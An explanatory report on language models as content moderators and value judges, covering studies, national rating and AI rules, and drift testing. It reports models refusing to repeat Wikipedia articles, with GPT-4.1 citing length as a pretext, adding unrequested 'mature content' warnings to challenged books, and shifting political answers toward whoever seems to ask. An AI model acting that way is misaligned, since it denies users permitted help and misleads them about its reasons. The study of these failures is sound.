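| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.58 |
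| GPT-4o, with a description of the community and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small model trained on the Reddit data, with the same context | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, a separate classifier trained for each community | 0.74 |

The first row is the most relevant to the difference between harm tests and value tests. A toxicity score, a typical tool for harm tests, was slightly worse than useless here for finding what people valued.

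With plain prompts, the models missed over 80% of the valued comments. The researchers examined 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often marked down short replies, in-jokes and casual swearing that communities had liked. It also overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

The 80% figure probably exaggerates the problem. Under the plain prompt, models had to say whether a comment was in the top 5% by upvotes. Applied literally, that threshold would produce a yes about 5% of the time, although half the comments in the test qualified. Prompts that made the models reason first, or consider Schwartz's values, cut the miss rate by nearly 30 percentage points but hardly raised AUROC. The models answered yes more often without getting much better at telling the comments apart. The AUROC of 0.62 is therefore better evidence of weakness, though the prompted models gave only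 yes-or-no answers, which usually produce a somewhat lower AUROC than a classifier's graded scores.

Upvotes may also be a poor measure of values. People vote on what they see, so early comments have an advantage, and votes attract more votes. In a political community, an upvote may only mean "I agree". Goyal and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. The comments they used date from May 2016 to February 2017, a period that included an American presidential election, and they trained and tested the classifiers on comments from the same months. ModernBERT could therefore learn which subjects were popular in that period, an advantage GPT-4o lacked.

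The researchers conclude that value depends fundamentally on the community. But a single ModernBERT trained on all 15 communities scored 0.73, almost the same as the separate classifiers, so most of what it learned seems to hold across Reddit.

### Does the verdict follow the rule?

Anyone who moderates with a policy prompt assumes that the model's verdict depends on the policy. Ordinary accuracy scores cannot confirm this, because a model with its own fixed idea of "unsafe" will score well whenever the policy agrees with it. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) presents DECO, a test that distinguishes following the policy from applying a fixed idea of "unsafe".

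The first of the study's three rules forbids severely or persistently offensive wording, the second forbids harmful intent on the writer's part, and the third forbids usable instructions for doing harm. Asking a chatbot how to kill a person and get away with it breaks the second rule but not the third, because the question contains no instructions. Llama-3.1-70B called it unsafe under both rules.

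In the paired test, a model judges the same text twice, once under each of two rules, and gets credit only if both verdicts are right. A model that ignores the rules can still get credit when both lead to the same verdict. The table gives the results for texts on which the rules about intent and instructions lead to different verdicts. On these texts, a model that always gives the same answer gets no credit, and one that tosses a coin for each verdict would get credit 25% of the time.

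| Model | Civil Comments (public comments) | X-Sensitive (posts on sensitive subjects) | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat (messages to a chatbot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 39% | 53% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 34% | 47% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28% | 22% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 29% | 24% | 15% |

On ToxicChat, all four models did worse than the coin-flip baselines. They were better at separating offensive wording from intent. On that task, GPT-5.2 got between 41% and 78% of the differing pairs right.

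To produce the right answers, GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as how many practical steps it described, and fixed formulas turned the scores into verdicts. Five people then judged 200 of the texts under each rule. Their majority verdict matched the formulas' verdict 82% of the time for the wording rule, 84% for the intent rule and 98% for the instructions rule. The sample deliberately included many texts that get different verdicts under different rules, so mistaken labels probably don't explain results as low as 7%.

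*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness when a rule permitted something that models usually flag. It tested more than 20 models on 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, including one for live chat about video games that allowed most insults. When GPT-4.1 flagged a text, it was right 72% of the time under the rules for shopping reviews, but only 51% of the time under the rules for game chat. Some of that drop would be expected even from a careful model, because a permissive rule leaves fewer real violations to find, so false alarms make up a larger share of what the model flags. Three language models wrote most of the labels, and people settled the cases on which all three disagreed.

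Neither study tested a rule about how a story treats adultery. But a model that confuses intending harm with explaining how to cause it might also confuse showing adultery with approving of it, and the *Lady Chatterley* case depended on that distinction.

### Warnings on challenged books

A model can express a judgement about a work without removing it or ranking it lower. For *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026), Yu, Knox and Wang asked six models 17 questions about each of 400 books, which produced 40,800 answers. Half the books had drawn formal complaints to American schools or libraries, among them *Beloved*, *1984* and *Gender Queer*, the memoir that Australia's Review Board had to reconsider. The other half came from the same periods and genres but had not drawn such complaints.

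The models refused to discuss a book only 30 times, or in 0.07% of answers, but they did give warnings. Phrases such as "mature content" appeared in 44.6% of answers about challenged books and 33.3% of answers about the others. The gap ranged from about 8 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Plus and Grok-4.1-Fast in between.

These warnings can work as private ratings. A mother who asks whether her 14-year-old should read a novel, and learns that it contains mature content, gets roughly what a classification board provides. The gap on that question was 13.5 points. A publisher can see and dispute a board's rating because it is public, but a chatbot gives its warning in a private conversation and may word it differently for the next parent. Even Rhode Island's commission told the distributor which books it had listed. If many parents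 consult the same few models, a book could lose readers even though nobody has restricted it. Yu and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not what parents did afterwards, so nobody knows how often this happens.

The gap does not prove that the models are biased against challenged books, because a good adviser would also warn about those books more often. The researchers estimate that about 65% of them contain sexual content, against 5% of the others. They argue that the models exaggerate, because 87.5% of answers about challenged books mentioned sexual content. But 44.5% of answers about the other books did too, about nine times the estimated share of those books that contain it. The models therefore understated the difference between the two groups. This may be partly because a keyword search can count a reassurance that a book contains no sex as a mention of sex.

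The wording of the question affected the gap in warnings between challenged and unchallenged books more than the choice of model did. The gap was 19 points when someone asked why a book had been challenged, which practically supplies the answer, and under 3 points when someone asked for a plot summary. When someone asked for the most explicit scenes, the models warned slightly more about the unchallenged books.

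### Political slant

China requires AI companies to make their models' output reflect "core socialist values", and the effect can be measured. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles and counted the refusals. DeepSeek's chat model refused to repeat about 31% of the articles on subjects that China censors, such as the persecution of Uyghurs. GPT-4.1 refused 4.9% of them and GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

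Slant is harder to establish in models whose makers do not have to follow an official ideology. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave the Political Compass Test, a common questionnaire, to six models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. All six came out left of centre. But when the questions seemed to come from a conservative Republican, the answers moved to the right, and the models that had started furthest left moved most. The usual tests may therefore partly measure how models adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking. They also measure opinions, and a moderator with left-wing opinions could still apply a neutral rule fairly.

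Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing moderation itself in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*. They had six models adopt the views of imaginary people with extreme politics and then decide whether content was harmful. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the models flagged different content depending on the views they had adopted. On political content, their decisions tended to protect the side whose views they had adopted. A platform that checked only accuracy would miss this, and changing a prompt is much easier than filling a board with loyal members.

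Safety training seems to offer some protection against political personas. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) used a hate speech task to compare models with strong safety training and models with very little. The first group resisted the personas better and was more accurate, at 69.0% against 64.1%. But whatever makes a model resist a partisan instruction may also make it ignore a legitimate rule, such as one allowing insults in a game chat. Nobody has shown how to make a model resist the partisan instruction and still follow the legitimate rule.

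### Seven systems and one sentence

A platform also chooses a standard when it chooses a supplier. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built over 1.3 million sentences by inserting the names of 125 groups into templates, such as "All [group] are" followed by an insult. They ran the sentences through Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3, Google's Perspective API and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral. Each system gave each sentence a hate score between 0 and 1.

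Hateful sentences about "woke people" scored an average of 0.42 on OpenAI's service and 0.94 on Mistral's. For Christians, the averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.97, depending on the service. These gaps probably overstate the disagreement about what to remove, because the systems use different scales. The researchers worked out that OpenAI's service flags a sentence at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that scored 0.5 on both.

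Mistral's and OpenAI's moderation services disagreed about friendly sentences by more than differences in their scoring scales can explain. When a sentence praised members of the Ku Klux Klan, Mistral's service gave it an average score above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave it 0.03. Mistral's service apparently responded to whom the sentence was about, and OpenAI's to how it described them. Either approach is defensible. Praise for the Klan offends against racial equality, which is a good reason to remove it under a value test, but the sentence itself insults nobody.

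Fasching and Lelkes gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, to see how each interpreted the term. Their experiment therefore serves as a modern test of Justice McKenna's theory that experience makes vague words precise, and the results count against it. The experiment does not show how much the models would disagree if they all received the same detailed rule. The test sentences were also artificial and in English, and real posts give more clues about what the author meant.

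### When the version changes

A model's standard can change on the day its maker replaces the model, whereas film boards' standards usually drifted over years. The clearest evidence comes from tasks that resemble moderation. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A later version of Claude Opus had an acceptance rate 52 percentage points lower than an earlier version's on the same 183 papers. For Gemini, the drop was 53 points on 60 papers. No paper went from rejection to acceptance. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers, so chance does not explain the drops.

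*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs, each an older and a newer version of a model that had graded the same student essays. Strictness changed significantly in all five, with the newer version stricter in some pairs and more lenient in others. A platform that set its cut-off score to suit one version could therefore find that the next removes far too much or far too little.

The evidence on moderation itself is more limited. In the summer of 2025, Dai and colleagues repeated their study of Wikipedia articles roughly every two weeks. Between 18 August and 1 September, the share of articles about Israel's global image that GPT-4.1 refused rose from 20% to 60%, though OpenAI had announced no change. But the study used only about ten articles per topic, so the rise came from about four articles.

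Dai and colleagues checked a similar rise in refusals of articles about abortion by running some of the requests 100 more times. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused the main article on abortion 88 times. It also refused an article on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had never refused that one in the regular checks. So for borderline texts, a single run doesn't reliably show what the model usually does. The researchers concluded that refusals of articles about abortion probably did increase, but they could only speculate about why. In nearly 70% of its refusals, GPT-4.1 cited the article's length, although it had repeated hundreds of longer articles.

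A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 the same political questions every day. On 6 of 29 days, the model reported a different training cut-off date, wrote longer comments and scored proposed reforms slightly lower, though its scores for presidential actions hardly changed. Anthropic had apparently served a different model or configuration on those days, and a user could have noticed only by asking the model about itself.

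A model's verdicts seem fairly stable as long as nobody changes the model. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged identical complaints a second time and gave the same decision in 97.2% of cases. At that rate, though, a platform with a hundred million posts a day would get a different decision on about 2.8 million of them if it judged them all again.

### Errors and disputes

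Most of the models in these tests are out of date. The newest model that Goyal and colleagues prompted was GPT-5-mini, and the newest that Zhang and colleagues used was GPT-5.2. The answers about books date from February 2026, and Anthropic released five versions of Opus between then and September. No one seems to have published a rerun of any of these three tests on models from late 2026. DECO and the test by Dong and colleagues both found that models have trouble following the rule they are given. That agreement makes the result more credible, although the two tests shared at least one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison of conference reviews is the most current evidence, since it covers models released as recently as November.

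Better models will probably fix some of the failures. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that all the models they tested struggled with irony, which careful readers often understand. In *Who Speaks Matters* (2025), Malik, Sharma and colleagues found that hints about a speaker's ethnicity could change whether a model judged a sentence hateful, but that larger models were more robust. OpenAI's moderation service made what almost any reader would call a mistake when it flagged a passage about Joe Biden's family as violent because the passage described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter.

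Other disagreements would remain even if a model understood every text perfectly. People can agree on what a sentence about the Klan means but not on whether to remove it, or on what happens in *Gender Queer* but not on whether it needs a warning. The conference reviews are similar, because one version of Claude Opus could be much stricter than the other without either misreading a paper.

In DECO's human check, two people given the same written rules agreed 83% of the time on whether a text contained usable instructions, but only 71% of the time on whether its author had harmful intent. A model that matched the official intent labels 95% of the time would have learned one view of intent very well, but many reasonable people would still reject its verdicts.

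A practical way to tell an error from a dispute is to give several careful people the written rule and the full context. If they agree with each other but not with the model, the model is probably wrong. If they remain divided, somebody has to choose a standard, and a better model will not make that choice less disputed. It may make the choice matter more, since Civelli and colleagues found that larger models kept more consistently to whatever ideology they were given.

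## 2023 to 2026: governments and rating boards bring AI into their own judgements

Governments and rating boards now have to choose standards for the AI systems they use, approve or buy. In Britain, software flags scenes and a person sets the rating, while Australian law lets software issue the rating. China and the United States have set value standards for what AI systems write.

### HBO Max's British catalogue

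The streaming service HBO Max launched in Britain on 26 March 2026. Roseveare (2026), in *BBFC to deliver age ratings for HBO Max in UK*, reported that every film, episode and special on it would carry a rating from the British board, which would reuse its existing ratings and produce new ones for the rest.

The board used an AI tool for the first time on this job. The tool marks where a programme contains content such as violence, nudity or bad language. Compliance officers, as the board now calls its examiners, review what the tool has marked, set the age rating and write the advice for viewers. BBFC (2026) reported that the entire catalogue took six months and would otherwise have taken about 1,570 officer working days.

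The first figure is calendar time and the second is labour. Without the tool, about a dozen officers working full time could also do 1,570 days of work in six months. The board did not announce how many officer days the job took with the tool, so outsiders cannot calculate the saving. When BBFC staff tested an early prototype, developed with Amazon Web Services, they estimated that it might save 60% of the time. At that rate the catalogue would still have needed about 630 officer days.

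In the same test, the prototype was 80% accurate at identifying content issues, which seems to be the only accuracy figure the board has published. *Broadcast* reports that the board tested the tool against its nine main content issues before using it for HBO Max, but gives no results. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't separate false alarms from missed scenes. An officer can dismiss a false alarm in a minute or two, but a missed scene can lead to a wrong rating unless the officer watches the whole programme. If officers did that for every title, the tool could hardly have saved much time. Human review therefore protects viewers better against false alarms than against missed scenes.

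Mira, a tool the BBFC is developing with a government grant of nearly £1 million, also does some of the judging. The board says Mira records the strength and severity of each issue as well as its timing. An officer who reads that a fight is "severe" has already received an opinion about it. But these opinions are mostly about what a film shows. A tool that looks for violence, nudity and swearing might find nothing to mark in a quiet film that approves of adultery.

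The person who makes the final decision may soon work for the streaming service. The board plans to let HBO Max rate its own future releases under the British guidelines, as Netflix and Prime Video already do. At Prime Video, the board trains the staff and audits their ratings.

*FPB plans AI-powered oversight of streaming, social platforms* (Malinga, 2026) reported in September that South Africa's Film and Publication Board had approved an AI strategy but had not yet started using generative AI. Its acting chief executive, Makhosazana Lindhorst, wants to explore the technology over the next three to five years for monitoring, classification and case management, partly to make decisions more consistent. The board already has software that searches social media and the wider internet for keywords and alerts human monitors.

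According to Malinga, South African law aims to protect people from moral as well as emotional and psychological harm. Moral harm raises the same problem as the first principle of Hollywood's Code. A board that wanted an AI system to rate films for moral harm would have to specify in the instructions which morals are better.

### Australia lets software decide

In Australia, the communications minister can approve a "classification tool", and the law then treats the tool's ratings as decisions of the Classification Board. Netflix's tool was the first. *Pilot of the Netflix Classification Tool*, by the Department of Infrastructure, records that the minister approved a trial in October 2016 and would approve the tool permanently only if the evaluation was satisfactory.

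Australian Classification's *Develop and use a classification tool* defines a tool as "a questionnaire, computer program or other interface" with which a person or an AI can classify content. It does not identify which of the four approved tools use AI. Approval depends more on a tool's results than on whether it uses AI. A tool has to produce ratings consistent with the Board's, be able to refuse classification, and respond to changes in the national rules. It sends each rating to a public database, and its owner cannot keep any rating out.

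The Board can replace any tool's rating if it would have given a different one, or if the advice to viewers is misleading, incorrect or grossly inadequate. The Classification Board published these figures for 2024–25:

| Tool | Decisions | Checked | Replaced | Rating raised | Rating lowered | Only the advice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARC (online and mobile games) | 394,619 | 4,621 | 3,841 (83%) | 1,892 | 300 | 1,649 |
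| Netflix | 2,237 | 46 | 32 (70%) | 2 | 8 | 22 |
| Spherex (films from various suppliers) | 1,110 | 19 | 11 (58%) | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Amazon | 3,907 | 22 | 7 (32%) | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The Board picks decisions to check because someone has complained, the media have taken an interest or the content worries the public, and its checks of games concentrate on shooters, gore and simulated gambling. The 83% is therefore not an error rate for all decisions. The replacements do show that, by the Board's own standard, at least 1% of the IARC tool's decisions and at least 1.4% of Netflix's were wrong in their rating or advice. To estimate the true rate, the Board would need to check a random sample, and its statistics include no results from one.

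Accredited classifiers, who rate films for the industry after taking the Board's training and passing an exam, do not obviously do better. The Board looked closely at 79 of their decisions and replaced 62% of them.

Netflix and Amazon also have an interest in the result, because their tools rate their own catalogues and a lower rating opens a title to a larger audience. If the tools were lenient, the Board would probably raise more of their ratings than it lowered. It did this with Amazon's ratings but lowered more of Netflix's than it raised. The Board made too few checks to draw much from either result.

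Software can apply a change in the standard quickly. In September 2024 Australia began to require an M rating (not recommended under 15) for games with paid random rewards, and R 18+ for games that simulate gambling. The IARC tool gave 7,501 games an R 18+ that year, up from 1,944 the year before, and the new rule probably explains most of the rise. The Australian Classification Board, which had the equivalent of 4.6 full-time members, could not have re-rated that many games by hand. But the tool would have applied a badly written rule just as quickly. The Board's *Classification Board Corporate Plan on a Page 2026–27* mentions "inconsistent industry self-classification" and commits the Board to monitoring the accuracy of all four tools.

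### China turns values into an exam

China's rule applies to what AI systems themselves produce. Several ministries issued the Interim Measures in July 2023. According to ETO AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, they cover services offered to the mainland public, but not systems that companies or universities develop and use without offering them to the public. Anyone who provides or uses a covered service must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", twelve official values that include democracy, equality and patriotism.

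No engineer could test a chatbot against a list like that. A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 makes it more specific. In the English version, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, content violates the core socialist values if it does any of the following:

- incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
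- endangers national security or interests, or harms the national image
- incites separatism, or undermines national unity or social stability
- promotes terrorism or extremism
- promotes ethnic hatred
- promotes violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreads false and harmful information
- breaks any other legal ban on content

Some of these, such as the one on terrorism, are close to harm tests. "Harming the national image" is a value test, because an accurate account of a famine or a massacre could fail it. It also protects only one side, much as O'Connor's list protected British officers in India from unflattering portrayals. Democracy is one of the twelve values but is not among the eight items.

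The standard names 31 risks altogether. The others concern discrimination, business misconduct, the rights of individuals, and answers that are badly wrong or useless in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider writes banks of test questions, updates them at least once a month, and has to meet these marks:

| What the test measures | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
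| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| The model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The questions in the last test have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs. A chatbot has to answer most of them, so a company cannot pass by making it refuse to discuss politics. Under the first test, the answers should not harm the national image. Film censors mostly removed material, but a company that wants to pass both tests has to teach its model what to say about these subjects.

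The first pass mark is lenient on any single risk because it covers all 31 together. The bank needs only 50 questions about subversion, so a random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 might contain 25 of them. A model that got all 25 wrong would lose 2.5 percentage points and could still pass. Regulators are unlikely to overlook this, so they probably look at more than the total.

The legal duty to uphold the values comes from the Measures. The standard is officially recommended, as the "T" in GB/T 45654 indicates, but its drafters wrote it to support the registration and testing of AI services. CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard to release new models. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reported in October that enforcement of China's AI rules had intensified, mainly because of requirements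 to label AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

A model could do well on such an exam without being able to defend the values in an argument. *ABench* (Yang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 2,895 questions about values such as human rights, democracy, national security and harmony. The values came from official Chinese frameworks and sociological literature. Each question gave the model a role, such as doctor or diplomat, and contained a hidden trap. An American model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the highest average score, 87 out of 100. The best Chinese model scored 61, and a model from Baidu, which helped to draft the national standard, came last with 27.

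*ABench* is not the official exam, and its results don't show which models would pass that exam. Another Chinese model, from ByteDance, wrote the marking criteria and graded the answers, though two other models that regraded a sample ranked the tested models in the same order. More importantly, *ABench* rewards a reasoned defence of a value, while the national standard mostly checks that forbidden content is absent, so a bland answer can meet the national standard and still score poorly on *ABench*.

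### "Woke AI" and American purchasing

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be accurate and to state uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

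The word "intentionally" narrows this definition a good deal, since a model that leans left only because of its training text would not violate the ban on building in partisan judgements. The exception for accessible judgements narrows it too. It seems to let a developer instruct its model to favour a view if users can easily see the instruction, which would make the second condition partly a rule about disclosure.

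The order is less neutral about its targets. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of the ideological biases and social agendas it wants to keep out. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had described this as the order's main target. A rule against all ideology that names only one side's ideas encourages officials to enforce it against that side, and so tests values.

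In follow-up guidance issued on 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies how to put the two conditions into their contracts. He set no test or passing score, but agencies must at least obtain the developer's rules on acceptable use, a technical description of the model, guidance for users and a way to send feedback about answers that violate the principles.

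If the agency wants more, it can ask for the model's standing instructions, the types of output its filters block, and the results of bias tests. One suggested test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, much like comparing how a board treats similar films from opposite sides. An agency can also ask what a developer changed to comply with another government's rules, so a company that had adjusted its model for China's exam might have to disclose that.

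Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy issued its instruction for carrying out the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), in May. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them too. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

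The American rule is legally much narrower than the Chinese one. It binds federal agencies when they buy AI, and the guidance expressly avoids regulating how the rest of the country uses it. A company that rejects the American terms loses federal contracts but can still sell the same model to everyone else, while one that rejects China's values cannot lawfully offer its service to the mainland public.

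In practice the gap may be smaller, because a company that prefers to maintain a single model may give all its customers the version its largest buyer wants. Hollywood's Code likewise got its force from the big cinemas rather than from law.

### Who can dispute the result

| | Who wrote the standard | What an outsider can read | Who can dispute a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British tool | The board, after consulting the public | The guidelines, but no accuracy figure for the tool in use | Viewers can complain to the board |
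| Australian tools | Federal, state and territory ministers agreed the code; tool owners program the logic | The code, the guidelines and every rating | Viewers can complain to the Board; a tool's owner or a publisher can ask for a check |
| China's rules | Ministries wrote the Measures; state bodies, universities and companies drafted the standard | Both texts, but not necessarily a provider's questions | Users can complain to the provider |
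| U.S. purchasing rule | The president and his budget office | The order and the guidance; vendors give their documents to the agency | Agency staff can report an answer; a vendor can correct a fault before it loses the contract |

Only the British board regularly asks a large sample of the public what its standard should be. In China, Baidu, DeepSeek and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei were among the companies that helped to draft the national standard, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The companies must meet the standard they helped to write, as the Hollywood studios had to with the Code, but they could not change the values that the ministries had already set.

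The Chinese standard requires each provider to accept complaints from users and the public and to set a time limit for handling them. A provider can correct a mistaken refusal but cannot waive the ban on harming the national image. It must also announce limits on how often a user may enter "illegal or unhealthy" material and take measures, such as suspending the service, against anyone who exceeds them. Someone who keeps asking about a forbidden subject could therefore lose access to the chatbot.

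Viewers in Australia have an easier route. *New classification tool approved for Prime Video content ratings*, from Australia's Minister for Communications, confirms that they can complain to the Board about a tool's rating just as they would about one of the Board's own. Tool owners get less opportunity to respond than human classifiers do. Before the Board replaces an accredited classifier's rating, it must give its grounds in writing and allow seven days for a reply. For a tool, Australian Classification's published procedure mentions only notice to the owner after the new decision is made, although the Board also gives tool owners regular feedback. Owners have more need of the reasons, because a fault in a tool's logic will probably affect other titles too, while a classifier's mistake may affect only one film.

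## Publishing the standard and detecting when it changes

Australia publishes its classification code and every rating that an approved tool issues, so critics can compare the ratings with the code. A platform that ranks posts by the values they express would have to publish more, because its standard consists of definitions, weights, a prompt and a model. Changing any of these can change what people see.

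### What to disclose

| What the platform publishes | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The definition of each value, with its scale and examples | Whether other people, given the same words, would label posts the same way |
| The weight of each value, including the default | Which values the ranking favours |
| The full policy prompt, with dated earlier versions | Whether the rule existed before the post did, and whether it singles out one side |
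| The model's version and settings, with dates | Whether verdicts changed when the model did |
| The actions a verdict can trigger | Whether a bad score means a warning, a lower position or removal |
| Government requests, granted and refused | Whether a state got posts removed, or a definition or weight changed |

A platform that counts only removal orders can easily make the last item misleading. A ministry can also bury posts by having the platform change a ranking weight, and that request would go unreported. A useful entry would name the agency, the law it relied on, and what the platform changed. If a court forbids this during an investigation, the platform can usually still publish the number of requests and add the rest later.

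A platform could publish every word of its prompt and still leave out some of the instructions that govern the model's verdict. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model receives instructions in layers, and that the model maker's layer takes priority over the platform's. Lawfare reports that Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for its Claude chatbots, but that other AI companies keep theirs private.

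A summary of the prompt is not enough either. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini sort requests for playlists on a music platform into categories such as hate and self-harm. They reworded the policy several times while trying to keep its meaning. The model was almost equally accurate with a version that had altered punctuation and a shortened version, at 78.9% and 79.0%, but it gave different verdicts on some of the same requests. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of each change and the reason for it, but worry that documenting every small edit would be too much work. Saving the old text takes almost no effort, however, and only writing the explanations takes time.

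Few users will read the published standard. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, cites research showing that people often first learn of a platform's rule when they break it. Publication mostly helps researchers, journalists and campaigners, who can then tell the public.

### Would publication help people cheat?

Neumann and colleagues mention that some volunteer moderators may keep their prompts secret because they fear that publishing them would make the rules easier to evade. They do not measure how often this happens. The fear is most reasonable for fraud and spam, where someone who knows the rule can reword a message to get past it without changing the scam.

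Under a value test, much of what looks like cheating is compliance. If a comedian learns that a platform demotes contempt for religious believers and rewrites his joke to mock a doctrine instead, the rule has worked. But some people would still cheat. The writers of *The Letter* satisfied Hollywood's Code with a few minutes of retribution, and an author could try to satisfy a model with a pious last paragraph. Rewarding a value is also risky, because once companies know that "caring" raises a post, they will fill their advertisements with caring language.

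Keeping the standard secret does little to stop people gaming it, since a marketing firm can post a thousand variations and work out the weights from the results. Secrecy mostly hides the rules from ordinary authors, who can't run such tests and would have followed the rules if they knew them. A sensible compromise is to publish the standard but withhold the means of detection, such as the list of signals that flag a post for closer review.

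### A reference set of 1,000 posts

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that published rules force any change to be explicit. This is true of changes to the text of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, but not always of changes in the models themselves. The text is partly a target that usually runs up to three months ahead of what the models do, and a model can also change while the text stays the same.

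To detect such changes, a platform can keep a fixed reference set of posts and have its system judge them again at intervals. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a frozen set of tests whenever the model, its prompt or the documents it draws on change. *RADE* (2026) measures drift as the share of items whose outcome differs between two versions.

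Suppose a platform demotes posts that mock "a religion or its believers". It decides to become more lenient and demote only posts that mock believers. In the same week, its supplier replaces the model. The platform runs its 1,000 reference posts through three combinations, with these invented results:

| Combination | Posts demoted | Newly demoted | Newly released | Verdicts changed from the row above |
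|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, old model | 200 | | | |
| Old policy, new model | 260 | 75 | 15 | 90 (9%) |
| New policy, new model | 190 | 10 | 80 | 90 (9%) |

Only the model changed between the first and second rows, and only the policy changed between the second and third. Nobody at the platform chose the 90 changes that came from the model. The stricter model nearly cancelled out the more lenient policy, so someone who compared only the totals before and after, 200 and 190, would think that almost nothing had happened.

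Comparing individual posts before and after is better, but the platform still needs the middle row. If the new policy released 40 of the posts that the new model had begun to demote, the platform would find 100 posts with a different verdict instead of 180. It also could not tell which of those 100 changes it had intended.

The platform also needs to read the second set of 90 changes, because a new policy can have accidental effects. Suppose 62 of the 80 released posts mock only a doctrine, which the platform meant to allow. The other 18 mock believers and should have stayed demoted, and nothing in the new policy explains why 10 more posts were caught. In that case, the platform intended 62 of these 90 changes. The new wording caused up to 28 accidental changes and the new model up to 90, since a few in each group may be due to chance.

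To measure how much verdicts vary by chance, the platform runs every combination five times and uses the majority verdict on each post. Suppose that two single runs of the same combination differ on 20 posts on average. Majority verdicts vary no more than single ones, so chance probably explains at most about 20 of the 90 changes between the models. The direction of the changes is a second check, since random changes would go both ways about equally often, but the new model demoted 75 posts and released only 15.

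The noise differs so much between models that each platform has to measure its own. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models judge chatbot answers ten times each, at the setting meant to remove randomness. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the model and the test. At the highest rate, about 97 verdicts in 1,000 would flip, so the 90 changes in the example could be pure chance. The flips were concentrated in close cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdicts ever differed. Someone whose post is one of those might get a different result by posting it again.

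Spreading the runs over several days is safer. In *QuantiBias* (2026), researchers had two models label the same 150 answers again a day later. Claude's labels matched its earlier ones 95.3% of the time, but Gemini's had shifted even though the researchers had changed nothing. They then turned off automatic updates to the software they used to access Gemini. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a change in a version of Claude that its maker documents as fixed. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in all runs later. One component of its bias halved while another stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change.

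### When the policy and the model interact

The table's three rows give one way to separate the effects of the new policy and the new model. Testing the new policy with the old model gives another. Suppose that test demotes 140 posts. The new policy then accounts for 60 fewer demotions and the new model for 50 more, compared with 70 fewer and 60 more in the table. Both answers are valid because the effect of a new model can depend on the policy it applies. A platform that wants this fourth result has to run the test before the supplier withdraws the old model. One of the Gemini models that Ayyagari planned to test disappeared from the cloud service during the study.

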